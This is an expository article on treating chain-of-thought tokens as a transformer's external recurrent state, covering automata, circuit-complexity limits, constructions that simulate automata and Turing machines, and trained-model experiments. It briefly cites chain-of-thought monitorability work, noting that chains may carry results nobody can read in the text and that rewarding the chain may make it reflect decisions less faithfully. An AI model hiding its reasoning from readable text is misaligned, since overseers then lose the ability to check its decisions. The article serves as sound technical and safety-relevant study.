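# Chain-of-thought tokens as the external recurrent state of a transformer

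## Recurrent state, transformer layers and chain of thought

Chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes before its final answer and reads back as input. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers and no internal memory that they update from one word to the next. Recurrent networks, which dominated language processing before transformers, did have such a memory. Since 2021, researchers have shown that a transformer solves many more multi-step problems when it can write down intermediate results, and some of them now describe this text as a substitute for the missing memory.

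### States and finite automata

A state is a summary of the past that, together with future inputs, determines what a process does next. For a lamp with one switch, the state is whether the lamp is on now. This is enough to predict whether it will be on after three more flips, without knowing how many times the switch was flipped before.

A finite automaton, or state machine, consists of a finite set of states Q, an alphabet of input symbols Σ, a fixed transition rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol, a starting state q0, and a set F of accepting states, in which the machine's answer is "yes".

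The parity machine is about the smallest useful example. It decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It has two states, even and odd, and starts in even. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it. On the string 0011, the machine goes through even, even, odd and even, so the answer is "no". The lamp example works the same way. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses parity as its easy case of state tracking. In a state-tracking problem, a text lists a series of updates to some small world, and the solver has to work out the world's final state.

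*Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent* (Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) distinguishes a computational state from an observation, which holds only part of the information in the state. Its example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The last two numbers are a state, because adding them gives the next number. A record of only whether the latest number is greater than 1,000 is an observation, and someone who kept nothing else would have to start again from the beginning to continue the sequence.

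### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network keeps its state in a vector of numbers, the hidden vector h. On reading the input x_t at step t, it computes

h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

with the same function f at every step. In the simplest version, f multiplies the old vector and the new input by learned matrices, adds the two results and puts the sum through a nonlinear function. The equation has the same form as an automaton's transition rule, with a vector in place of a named state. For parity a single number would do, near 0 for even and near 1 for odd. Training doesn't force a network to arrange its numbers so tidily, which is why researchers once put a good deal of work into extracting automata from trained recurrent networks.

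Since h_t depends on h_(t-1), the network must compute its steps one at a time, and the number of steps grows with the length of the input. This helps with state tracking, and Merrill and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks could learn to follow a long series of rearrangements with just one layer. But it slows training, because the hardware could otherwise process all positions of a text at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* to remove this limitation. They calculated that a recurrent layer needs on the order of n sequential operations for an input of length n, while a transformer layer needs a constant number.

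### The forward pass of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and produces one next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally sets out the steps, which are outlined below.

The model first turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through each layer in turn. The 2017 model had six layers in the half that generates text, and its vectors had 512 entries. The numbers the network computes at each layer and position are its activations.

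Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets a position collect information from other positions. The layer computes three vectors from the activations at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. For position i it compares the query with the key of every position j, which gives a score

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. An exponential function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for position i is the weighted sum of the value vectors. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, so a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The second part is a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that came in and do not replace it.

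After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the next forward pass. This loop is called autoregressive generation.

Because of the mask, later tokens cannot alter the activations at earlier positions. The program can therefore store the keys and values of those positions in a KV cache and reuse them, instead of running the whole text through the network again for each new token. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cache speeds up generation, but a fresh run over the same tokens would reproduce everything in it.

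### Where information can go

This wiring limits where a transformer can use an intermediate result. Attention in layer 4 reads keys and values computed from the output of layer 3. A result that first appears at layer 3 of one position is therefore available from layer 4 upwards at that position and all later ones, but it can never reach layers 1, 2 or 3 of a later position. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the earlier activations within reach of position t at layer ℓ as those at positions t' < t and layers ℓ' < ℓ, and describes the contents of the cache as frozen in depth. Only the step that picks the next token reads the output of the top layer.

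So information moves only to higher layers and later positions. The only exception is the sampled token, which returns to the first layer as input and is processed by all the layers again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the large AI companies and several safety institutes, bases much of its argument on this constraint. Any chain of serial steps that is too long for the layers has to pass through the written text at some point.

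Some counting shows how different this is from a recurrent network. Treat the passage through one layer as one step, and take a text of 1,000 tokens and a network of six layers. In a transformer the longest path from the input to the next token has six steps, since every move to a later position also uses up a layer. In a network with recurrent layers, a path can also move sideways from token to token without climbing, so it can have about 1,006 steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, derive the general version, in which the depth of a transformer's forward pass depends mainly on its number of layers L and that of a recurrent network on L + T, with T the number of tokens. (A layer is not really a single operation, and their full formulas contain logarithmic terms for the sums inside it.)

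A generated token carries little information from the transformer's last layer back to its first. A token from a vocabulary of size V carries at most log2 V bits. That is about 15 bits for the 37,000 tokens of the 2017 English–German model, where the vector behind each token had 512 entries. Zhang and colleagues describe a recurrent network as passing on its state and a plain transformer as passing on an observation. For example, the token after "The capital of France is" contains almost no information about how the model arrived at it. But a model can also write an intermediate result, such as a number it has just computed, and the next forward pass can start from that number.

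### Chain of thought

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, turned this into a method. They argued that transformers struggled with arithmetic and with predicting the output of programs partly because they had to do everything in one forward pass, with the same amount of computation for easy and hard problems. They therefore trained the model to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes a line for each column: 9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1, then 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, carry 0. Each line contains the digits still to add, the digits of the sum so far and the carry, which is all the information needed to continue the addition.

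They trained models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten. Without a scratchpad the models failed completely on the longer numbers, but with one, accuracy rose steadily with model size. On small synthetic Python programs, a 137-billion-parameter model was right in 20% of cases when fine-tuned to give the result directly, and in 41.5% when fine-tuned to write out each executed line with the values of the variables. But after training on only 374 human-written problems, the model that wrote traces got 5% right and the one that answered directly got 10%. A written intermediate state helps only if the model has learned to write it correctly, and a long trace gives it many chances to make a mistake.

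Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without further training in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which gave the method its name. They put a few solved examples before the question, eight for most of the arithmetic tests, with the reasoning written out in ordinary sentences. The model then wrote out its own reasoning in the same way. With this method, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on a standard collection of mathematical word problems, beating a smaller model that others had trained for such problems. At the time, the method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

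In that work, the benefit disappeared when the examples put the reasoning after the answer, as one would expect if the text helps by feeding into later forward passes. One of the test problems was a form of parity in which a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. In the worked example, the model counts the flips and notes at the end that the total is odd. The count works as a state, though it is larger than the problem needs.

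Developers train today's reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before every difficult answer, so the models need no worked examples. The main training method is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model writes a chain and an answer, and the training program scores the answer. It then adjusts the model's weights to make chains that led to high scores more likely. In its pure form, this training does not score the chain. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain's tokens to activations because training shapes both only through what they contribute to the result. Developers can also reward the chain directly, for example for being short or following a certain style, but the same group warns that the text may then reflect the model's actual decisions less well.

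Chain-of-thought tokens differ from a recurrent network's hidden vectors in how training shapes them. Training a recurrent network works backwards through the hidden vectors and adjusts each one slightly to make it more useful to the next step. In current reasoning models, this backward calculation stops at every token because randomly sampling a token is not differentiable, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues explain in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Reinforcement learning searches mostly among texts that the model was already likely to write. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues expect this kind of training to keep the tokens much closer to human language than if they could be adjusted like hidden vectors, but allow that chains of thought may still become hard to read.

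### The five-cup task

A single puzzle will serve as the running example from here on. Five cups with the labels A, B, C, D and E stand in a row in that order. A list of swaps follows, each of which names two positions, and the question is in what order the cups stand at the end. Three swaps go like this:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ABCDE |
| positions 1 and 3 | CBADE |
| positions 3 and 5 | CBEDA |
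| positions 2 and 4 | CDEBA |

Five cups can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so the task has 120 possible states. There are ten different swaps, so a finite automaton for the task has a transition table with 1,200 entries. That is large for a diagram, but a person with a pencil can do the task easily by exchanging two letters on each line. A good chain of thought for the task looks like the right-hand column. Any line of it, together with the remaining swaps, is enough to finish the problem. A state takes less than seven bits, so in principle one token per swap would be enough.

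Unlike in parity, the order of the swaps matters here. Doing the second swap before the first gives EBADC after two steps, instead of the CBEDA shown in the table. The task still contains parity, because an even number of swaps always leaves the cups in one of 60 arrangements and an odd number in one of the other 60. A solver that has only counted the swaps can therefore rule out half the answers.

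How much state a solver needs also depends on the question. A solver that only has to say where cup A ends up can track that cup's position alone, which takes five states instead of 120. Merrill and colleagues pose this version of the problem, with balls instead of cups. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) ask for the complete order of five objects. They also allow any rearrangement as a single step, which changes little because a series of swaps can produce every rearrangement. They chose this task because many other tracking problems, including simulating finite automata, can be expressed as shuffling five or more objects.

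Recent papers still use variants as tests. In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), the network must track a hidden ball as five identical cups change places, with up to 16 swaps of neighbouring cups in training and up to 32 in the longer tests. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses a text version, with 1,000 room swaps in each document. Language models usually read any one swap correctly but have difficulty combining them. Of ten models, three got all five documents right by reasoning alone, and five got at most one right.

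## How written tokens let a fixed-depth transformer compute in sequence

A network with a few layers can easily track three swaps of the five cups, with or without written steps. Theorists therefore ask what happens when the list of swaps grows and the number of layers stays the same. To answer this, they compare transformers with Boolean circuits, where one can count the depth of a computation exactly.

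### The limit on a single forward pass

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that compute simple functions of bits, such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the size and depth of these circuits must grow with n.

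TC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve if gates may take any number of inputs and some of them compute a majority. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. In NC1 a gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is not even known whether TC0 equals P, the class of all problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

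A forward pass fits into TC0 because its depth is fixed too. The proof replaces every operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention requires majority gates because it averages over up to n positions. Each layer adds a constant number of gate levels, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of constant depth. The proof usually assumes log precision, which means the model stores each value in a number of bits proportional to log n, enough to write down a position in the text.

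The proven limit depends on the assumed numerical precision and rounding. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer stays within the smaller class AC0 if it uses a constant number of bits per number and rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. AC0 circuits have no majority gates and cannot compute parity once the input is long enough. The same paper confirmed the TC0 limit for transformers that use log-precision fixed-point numbers and round at every step.

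The five-cup task is probably outside TC0. In 1986 Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, so constant-depth circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of permutations that returns the objects to their original order exactly when the answer is yes. If TC0 circuits could handle such lists at every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Restricting the list to swaps doesn't make the task easier, because any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can solve the five-cup task at all lengths in one pass.

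Parity gives no such result, although a person would also work through it one symbol at a time. Circuits with majority gates can count the 1s all at once and check whether the count is odd, so parity lies in TC0. If a model does better on parity with a chain of thought, that may be because the written version is easier to learn.

The limit also does not apply to a list of any fixed length. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use this kind of tree to build transformers that run any finite automaton without writing any tokens. The depth of these transformers grows with the logarithm of the maximum input length. So no theorem rules out a model with a hundred layers tracking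 1,000 swaps without writing any tokens.

### One automaton step per token

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed how written tokens get around the limit. For any finite automaton, they constructed a transformer with fixed weights that runs the automaton one step at a time and writes each new state as a token. Given a start marker and n symbols, the model writes the starting state, then the state after each symbol, and finally a token for yes or no.

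To compute the state after symbol t, the model needs the previous state and symbol t. The previous state is easy to get because the model has just written it, so it is the newest input token. The symbol is earlier in the input, and attention has to find it among n candidates.

To do this, the model has to determine which step it has reached. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over t tokens, including the start marker, and the value is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 1/t. At input symbol j, such a head averages over all earlier tokens and outputs 1/j. At the written token for step t, it averages over the marker and the earlier written tokens and outputs 1/t. The model then has to find the symbol for which 1/j equals 1/t. Multiplying the two numbers does not identify this symbol, because the product is always largest for j = 1.

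Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. The model turns a number x into the four numbers (x, 1, −x, −1) and puts them through layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that subtracts the mean from a vector and scales the result to a fixed length. The mean is already 0 here, so the outcome is

φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

With φ(x) as the query and φ(y) as the key, the score is

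φ(x) · φ(y) = (xy + 1) / √((x² + 1)(y² + 1))

which is 1 if x equals y and less than 1 otherwise. At step 2, for example, x is 1/2, and the first three input symbols score 0.949, 1 and 0.990. The proof assumes that attention puts all its weight on the highest score, so the head returns the second symbol.

The feed-forward network then applies the transition rule. It can do this with one hidden unit for every pair of a state and a symbol. Each unit becomes active only when both are present, and then outputs the next state. For the five cups, this takes 1,200 units.

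Take a list of three swaps: positions 1 and 2, positions 2 and 4, positions 3 and 5. Once the model has written the starting order ABCDE, the next three passes go like this:

| Pass | Newest token | Swap fetched by attention | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | positions 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE | positions 2 and 4 | BDCAE |
| 3 | BDCAE | positions 3 and 5 | BDEAC |

Each order is a single token here, so the vocabulary needs 120 tokens for the states. Every pass uses the same layers and weights and carries out only one swap. The result then goes back in at the first layer, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 passes through the network in sequence.

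Writing down the state matters even more when an automaton makes random choices. Several sequences of states can produce the same string, so the string alone may not reveal the current state. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a generator of random strings and compares it with probabilistic automata, which choose each next symbol and state at random. If the model writes the state next to each symbol, the newest token contains everything the next choice depends on. The paper's transformer for this case needs no attention and only constant precision.

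### Simulating a Turing machine

The state of a finite automaton fits into one token. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general computer, also has one or more tapes, which are rows of cells where a moving head reads and writes symbols. The contents of a tape can grow without limit, so Merrill and Sabharwal have the model write down only the changes. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it writes and the direction each head moves.

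The model has to determine from these records what the cell under the head contains. It adds up all past moves to get the head's position. It then uses the layer-norm hash to find the latest earlier step at which the head was in the same place, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there. Suppose the head starts at cell 1, writes X and moves right, then writes Y and moves left. The two moves cancel out, so the head is back at cell 1. The latest record for that cell is the first token, so the cell contains X. If the model finds no record for a cell on a work tape, the cell is blank.

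Unlike in the cup task, no single token holds the whole state here, and the model has to go back through the full series of changes.

The proof depends on several idealisations. Attention gives equal weight to all positions with the highest score and none to the others, while real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Each layer can apply layer normalisation to a selected part of its input vector. For Turing machines, a position must also be able to attend to earlier positions without attending to itself. Numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the total number of tokens.

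### How much a given number of tokens buys

This construction lets a transformer with t(n) intermediate tokens do whatever a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also derived upper limits for log-precision transformers, with or without the special attention and normalisation. The table shows what these results imply for different numbers of tokens.

| Tokens for an input of length n | Enough for | Upper limit |
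|---|---|---|
| None | | TC0 |
| About log n | No known problem that is out of reach without them | Memory of about log n; Li and colleagues lower this to TC0 for fixed-point numbers |
| About n | Every finite automaton, and every problem that a Turing machine solves in linear time | Memory of about n, and time of roughly n² |
| About n² | Deciding whether a path leads from one point of a directed graph to another | Memory of about n², and time of roughly n⁴ |
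| Any polynomial in n | Every problem in P | P |

A chain of only log n tokens adds so little because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. Ten binary tokens, for example, can form 1,024 chains. Li and colleagues give the circuit a separate part for each chain. Each part takes its chain as given, checks whether the model would have written each token, and outputs the answer if so. With log n tokens, the number of chains is polynomial in n, so the circuit stays small enough and its depth stays constant, but n tokens would require exponentially many parts.

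The memory limit comes from a simulation in the other direction, in which a Turing machine runs the transformer. The machine stores the input and the tokens written so far. For each new token, it recomputes the forward pass from scratch, which takes only about log n extra memory, and then clears everything except the new token. Anything a chain carries forward must therefore be recoverable from the input and the written tokens, though recovering it may take a lot of computation. The time limit is larger than the number of tokens because each pass can attend to all earlier positions.

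Linear chains cannot handle all context-free languages, the class that covers nested structures such as matching brackets, unless a parsing method exists that takes roughly n² time. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including some, such as solving systems of linear equations, that one pass cannot solve unless TC0 equals P. But Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model are probably impractical.

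### Writing out a circuit

Li and colleagues reached a similar result by simulating Boolean circuits. Their transformer writes the output of one gate per token. The position vectors encode the circuit's wiring. Each one contains the type of the next gate and the numbers of the two gates or inputs that feed it. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the model writes the result. For example, a small circuit might compute NOT of the first input, then AND of that result and the second input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

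In this way, T tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep it is. Once a bit is written as a token, later steps can read it as input instead of using layers to recompute it. Li and colleagues use this to explain why rows of dots didn't help in Wei and colleagues' experiments, since a dot doesn't record any result.

Their transformer needs only constant precision, and its vectors grow with log n. But it needs different position vectors for each input length, because each length has its own circuit, so the theorem does not give one model that works on lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer keeps the same weights at every length but needs precision that grows with length. Real models have both fixed weights and fixed precision, so they are unlikely to run either construction exactly at every length, though they may still do so up to some useful length.

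### Depth in place of written steps

Some tasks that look serial can be done with far less depth than the number of steps suggests. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied one such task, called k-hop, in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. For example, the string baebcabebdea ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, so the answer after one hop is b. The last b before that one is followed by c, so the answer after two hops is c.

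Making k hops one by one takes k steps, but all positions of a transformer can look up their own first hop at the same time. In the next layer, each position can look up its target's first hop, which makes two hops, and another layer makes four. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops. Assuming an unproven conjecture about parallel computing, they also proved that the depth has to grow with log k unless the model is very wide.

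In this case, training found the shallow solution. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters with up to 16 hops. Four-layer models could do up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16, as the formula predicts. The trained models' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate targets in the construction.

Sanford and colleagues proved that, unless it is very wide, a single-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens to follow k hops, and that a number proportional to k is enough. For 1,024 hops, a transformer could use 12 layers in one pass, or one layer and roughly 1,024 written tokens. Recurrent networks also need at least k layers, unless they have a very large hidden state. It remained an open question how many tokens a transformer with two or more layers would need. A long chain of thought is weak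 evidence that a task needs many serial steps, because a deeper model may be able to do the same work without writing it down.

A transformer can also gain depth by running the same layers several times. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a Turing-machine simulation in which these loops replace some of the written steps.

### Low precision and bounded contexts

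Precision is a practical problem for the layer-norm hash because the scores of neighbouring symbols get closer as the list grows. At step 100, the right symbol scores 1 and the one after it scores only about five billionths less. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't represent a difference that small next to 1. Softmax attention would also need enormous weights to separate the two symbols.

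Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by allowing only the values −1, 0 and 1 inside the network and storing positions as binary digits. The gap between the best score and the next best then shrinks only slowly as the model grows. Softmax and rounding still introduce small errors, so after each attention layer a feed-forward network resets every value to the nearest of the three. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. They also wrote a program that turns Turing machines into working transformers and tested it on randomly chosen machines.

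The number of tokens is still proportional to the number of steps the Turing machine takes. But the transformer's depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of that number, so a longer computation may need a somewhat larger model. Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one construction that uses softmax attention and keeps the same weights for computations of any length, and it needs exponentially many tokens.

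A long chain also fills the context with records the model may no longer need. In a summarised chain of thought, the model writes a segment of reasoning, ends it with a summary and then continues from the summary alone. For a Turing machine, the summary contains the current state, tape contents and head positions. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that the context then has to grow only with the memory the machine uses, while the total number of tokens remains proportional to its running time. If the model summarises too often, it uses most of its tokens for copying, and if it summarises too rarely, the context gets too long, so the proof makes the length of each segment proportional to that of the summary or input it starts from.

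*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) uses a sliding window instead of explicit summaries. The model attends only to the most recent s(n) tokens, and each new token pushes the oldest out of the window, as in a queue. With this window, a transformer of fixed size and precision can solve exactly those problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n). The transformer must go through the whole queue to simulate each step of the machine, so a memory of 1,000 cells takes on the order of 1,000 tokens per step.

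In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduced the number of tokens needed per simulated step by using several queues of different sizes. Their model needs about s(n)^(6k/K) tokens per step, where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers. They estimate that K is between 1,000 and 10,000 in modern language models. With two tapes and a K of 6,000, the exponent is 1/500, so even a very large memory adds little more than a constant factor. Each head looks back a fixed distance, and the distances grow geometrically, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. In these results, the window length corresponds to the simulated machine's memory, and the number of tokens corresponds to its running time.

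### From constructions to trained models

All of these constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find them. Their upper limits are more robust, because training cannot produce weights that don't exist. Nowak and colleagues don't claim that training a model to do what theirs does would be feasible. Training may also miss the tree-like solution for automata. This solution needs no written tokens and only logarithmic depth, but transformers are hard to train on automata, and Brösamle and Eckstein concede that this part of their theory overestimates what models learn.

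Li and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of the five. Even shallow models did well when they wrote out the partial results. Because a chain of thought also gives the model more to learn from, they added a control in which the model had to predict the same partial results while reading the input but never received them back as input. On all three tasks that theorists believe are hard to parallelize, the control did worse than the chain of thought, and the gap was largest for shallow models. This is fairly direct evidence that feeding the results back helps beyond providing extra training signal.

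But the test conditions were favourable. The researchers designed the chains themselves and trained the models separately for each input length. They also scored each token given the correct earlier tokens, so no model had to continue from its own mistakes. The experiment shows that small transformers can learn a transition rule from many examples of its use, but it did not test whether a model would invent such a notation if training rewarded only its final answers.

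Brösamle and Eckstein tried a much longer computation. They trained small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by filling in digits and backtracking when it gets stuck. With a summary after every 512 tokens, a six-layer model learned the procedure well. A six-layer model that wrote one continuous chain did badly on long chains, even though it had trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Switching from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, although theories that assume log precision would suggest more precise numbers as the remedy. Adding two layers solved the problem, as Brösamle and Eckstein's theory suggests. The experiment supports their assumptions but doesn't settle the question, because it covers only one task and small models.

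They then trained a 12-layer model with summaries on easier puzzles, for which the program's chain had at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, each of which took one million to nine million tokens. The search needs no more memory for a hard Sudoku than for an easy one, so the model could keep working in segments of the length used in training. Every summary in its training traces also contained the solver's complete state.

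## In what sense the token sequence is a state

Merrill and Sabharwal designed their transformer to write down the automaton's state. Nobody designs an ordinary language model's chain of thought this way, and much of it reads like a person thinking aloud. Levy and colleagues argue that it is still a state because of how language models generate text, regardless of how a reader interprets the words.

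### The argument from the generation loop

In one thought experiment, a person has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but every ten seconds their memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval they can read the board, think a little and add one word. To solve a long problem, they have to leave intermediate results on the board. They may do several calculations in their head and write down only the last result, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand.

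The person corresponds to the model, the board to the text, and the ten seconds to one forward pass. Levy and colleagues treat the model as a function M that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one token. If S_0 is the user's input, each step is

S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ means that the program appends the new token to the sequence. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Generation applies the same function M again and again.
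2. Only the token sequence passes from one application to the next.
3. The KV cache is no exception, because the model could recompute it from the tokens.
4. The token sequence is therefore the state of the process.

They also object to the word "scratchpad" for this reason. A person uses a scratchpad to support a memory that also works without it, but the model has no other way to carry a result from one pass to the next.

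### What passes from one step to the next

The weights don't change while a model writes, so M stays the same throughout. But M is not strictly a function, because sampling can give different tokens after the same text. Levy and colleagues deal with this by counting the random seed as part of the call. So the internal state of the program's random number generator persists along with the tokens. The tokens determine the next token's probabilities, but the token itself also depends on the generator's state. This only slightly weakens the argument, because the model cannot read the generator or store anything in it.

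When tokens are sampled, however, they record random draws as well as storing results. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) stresses that the text so far determines the model's activations and its scores for the next token, and that only the draw comes after. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, two runs that start from the same text and draw different tokens have identical activations up to the draw. The token is the first difference between the runs and, apart from the random number generator, the only record of the draw.

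The formula also assumes that the program feeds everything the model has written back into it, which is often not true between turns of a conversation. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces delete the reasoning tokens once the model has answered. The next turn then starts from the visible conversation, without any information that appeared only in the reasoning.

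The cache can still count as a state even though the model can rebuild it from the tokens, apart from tiny rounding differences on real hardware. A recurrent network can also rebuild its hidden vector by reading all its inputs again, and the hidden vector is still a state.

A better reason to treat the two differently is how many serial steps each takes to rebuild. After 1,000 swaps of the cups, a one-layer recurrent network needs 1,000 sequential steps to recover its vector. A six-layer transformer can process all positions at once and rebuild its entire cache in six layers, even if the text contains 1,000 cup orders that the model originally needed 1,000 passes to write. The tokens therefore contain the results of the long serial computation, and the cache adds at most six layers of work to them. That work may still include intermediate results that nobody can read in the text.

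### A complete history is always a state

The claim that the token sequence is a state is hard to dispute but weak, because the complete past of any process counts as a state. For example, the full list of switch flips is a state of a lamp, and the full list of inputs is a state of a recurrent network, because the network's hidden vector depends on nothing else.

A state is useful when it leaves out details of the history that don't affect what follows. In automata theory, two histories lead to the same state if every possible continuation gives the same results after both. By this criterion, the 10^1000 different lists of 1,000 swaps fall into only 60 groups, because an even number of swaps can reach only half of the 120 orders of five cups. Writing down such a list takes about 3,300 bits, but identifying its group takes fewer than six.

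Levy and colleagues also say that a state is necessarily partial and only has to contain what the next step needs. Yet the S_k in their formula contains the user's input and every token after it. Their premises establish that S_k is a state, but their conclusion is about the reasoning tokens, which are only part of S_k. A row of dots after the question would also be part of S_k, even though it would not summarise anything.

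So the claim is interesting only if a small part of the text is sufficient. This means that the computation can continue correctly from the written state alone, with the rest of the history removed. Researchers can test for sufficiency by erasing parts of a chain. The generation loop is the same whether the model writes cup orders or dots, so the loop alone does not predict the results of these tests.

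### A growing text and a vector of fixed size

A recurrent network overwrites its fixed-size hidden vector at every step and loses whatever it has not learned to keep. A chain of thought keeps its earlier tokens as it grows. After 1,000 swaps, it may contain 1,000 cup orders, and attention has to find the newest. Wrong lines also stay in the text, where later passes may copy or correct them.

Every earlier sequence is a prefix of S_k, so S_k is also a log of its own past states. Levy and colleagues distinguish states from logs because a state serves future steps and different computations can lead to the same state. This distinction fits the hidden vector better than it fits a text that keeps everything. The summarised chains of Brösamle and Eckstein are closer to a recurrent vector because their program discards the old segment and keeps only the summary.

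The transformer can also reread its input. A recurrent network sees each swap once and has to update its vector then, while a transformer can go back to the list at any time. Its written state therefore doesn't have to repeat anything from the prompt, but the model may also ignore what it has written and work out the answer from the list again. If the list is short enough for the model's layers to process directly, a correct final answer is only weak evidence that the model used the written orders.

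The two kinds of state also differ greatly in size. The following table compares what they can hold with what two tasks require.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Needed for the order of five cups | 6.9 |
| Needed for the order of 52 playing cards | 225.6 |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | at most 16.6 |
| A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers | at most 65,536 |

One token can hold more than enough information to track the cups, and could even specify the order of eight of them. The order of a deck of cards would take at least 14 tokens, and every bit of the vector would take almost 4,000.

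These figures are upper limits, and the actual gap between a vector and a token is smaller. Small changes to the numbers in a vector often make no difference to the result, so a network cannot use every bit separately. The vector also can't contain more information about a text than the text itself does, which is at most about 1,660 bits for a prompt of 100 tokens. Most of what a vector holds beyond a token is results the model has already computed from the text, such as comparisons and intermediate values.

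A written cup order also records finished work. The list of swaps already determines the order, so writing it down adds no information, but it saves the next pass from deriving the order again. The earlier text does not determine a randomly drawn token, so if that token is lost, no calculation can recover it.

### Autoregression and recurrence

Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict Levy and colleagues, because they say that autoregression does not pass on the full state. In a recurrent process, the network computes its new hidden state from earlier hidden states:

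h_t = g(h_(t-1), ..., h_(t-k))

In an autoregressive process, it has only the tokens o that came out of those states:

h_t = g(o_(t-1), ..., o_(t-k))

These tokens are observations in the sense of the Fibonacci example.

Zhang and colleagues' main example is chess. To choose a move, a model has to work out where the pieces stand. If it then writes only the move, its representation of the board does not return to the first layer, and for the next move it has to reconstruct the position from the list of moves. They describe this as starting from scratch, which is slightly exaggerated, because attention can reuse earlier activations, though only in higher layers than the ones that produced them.

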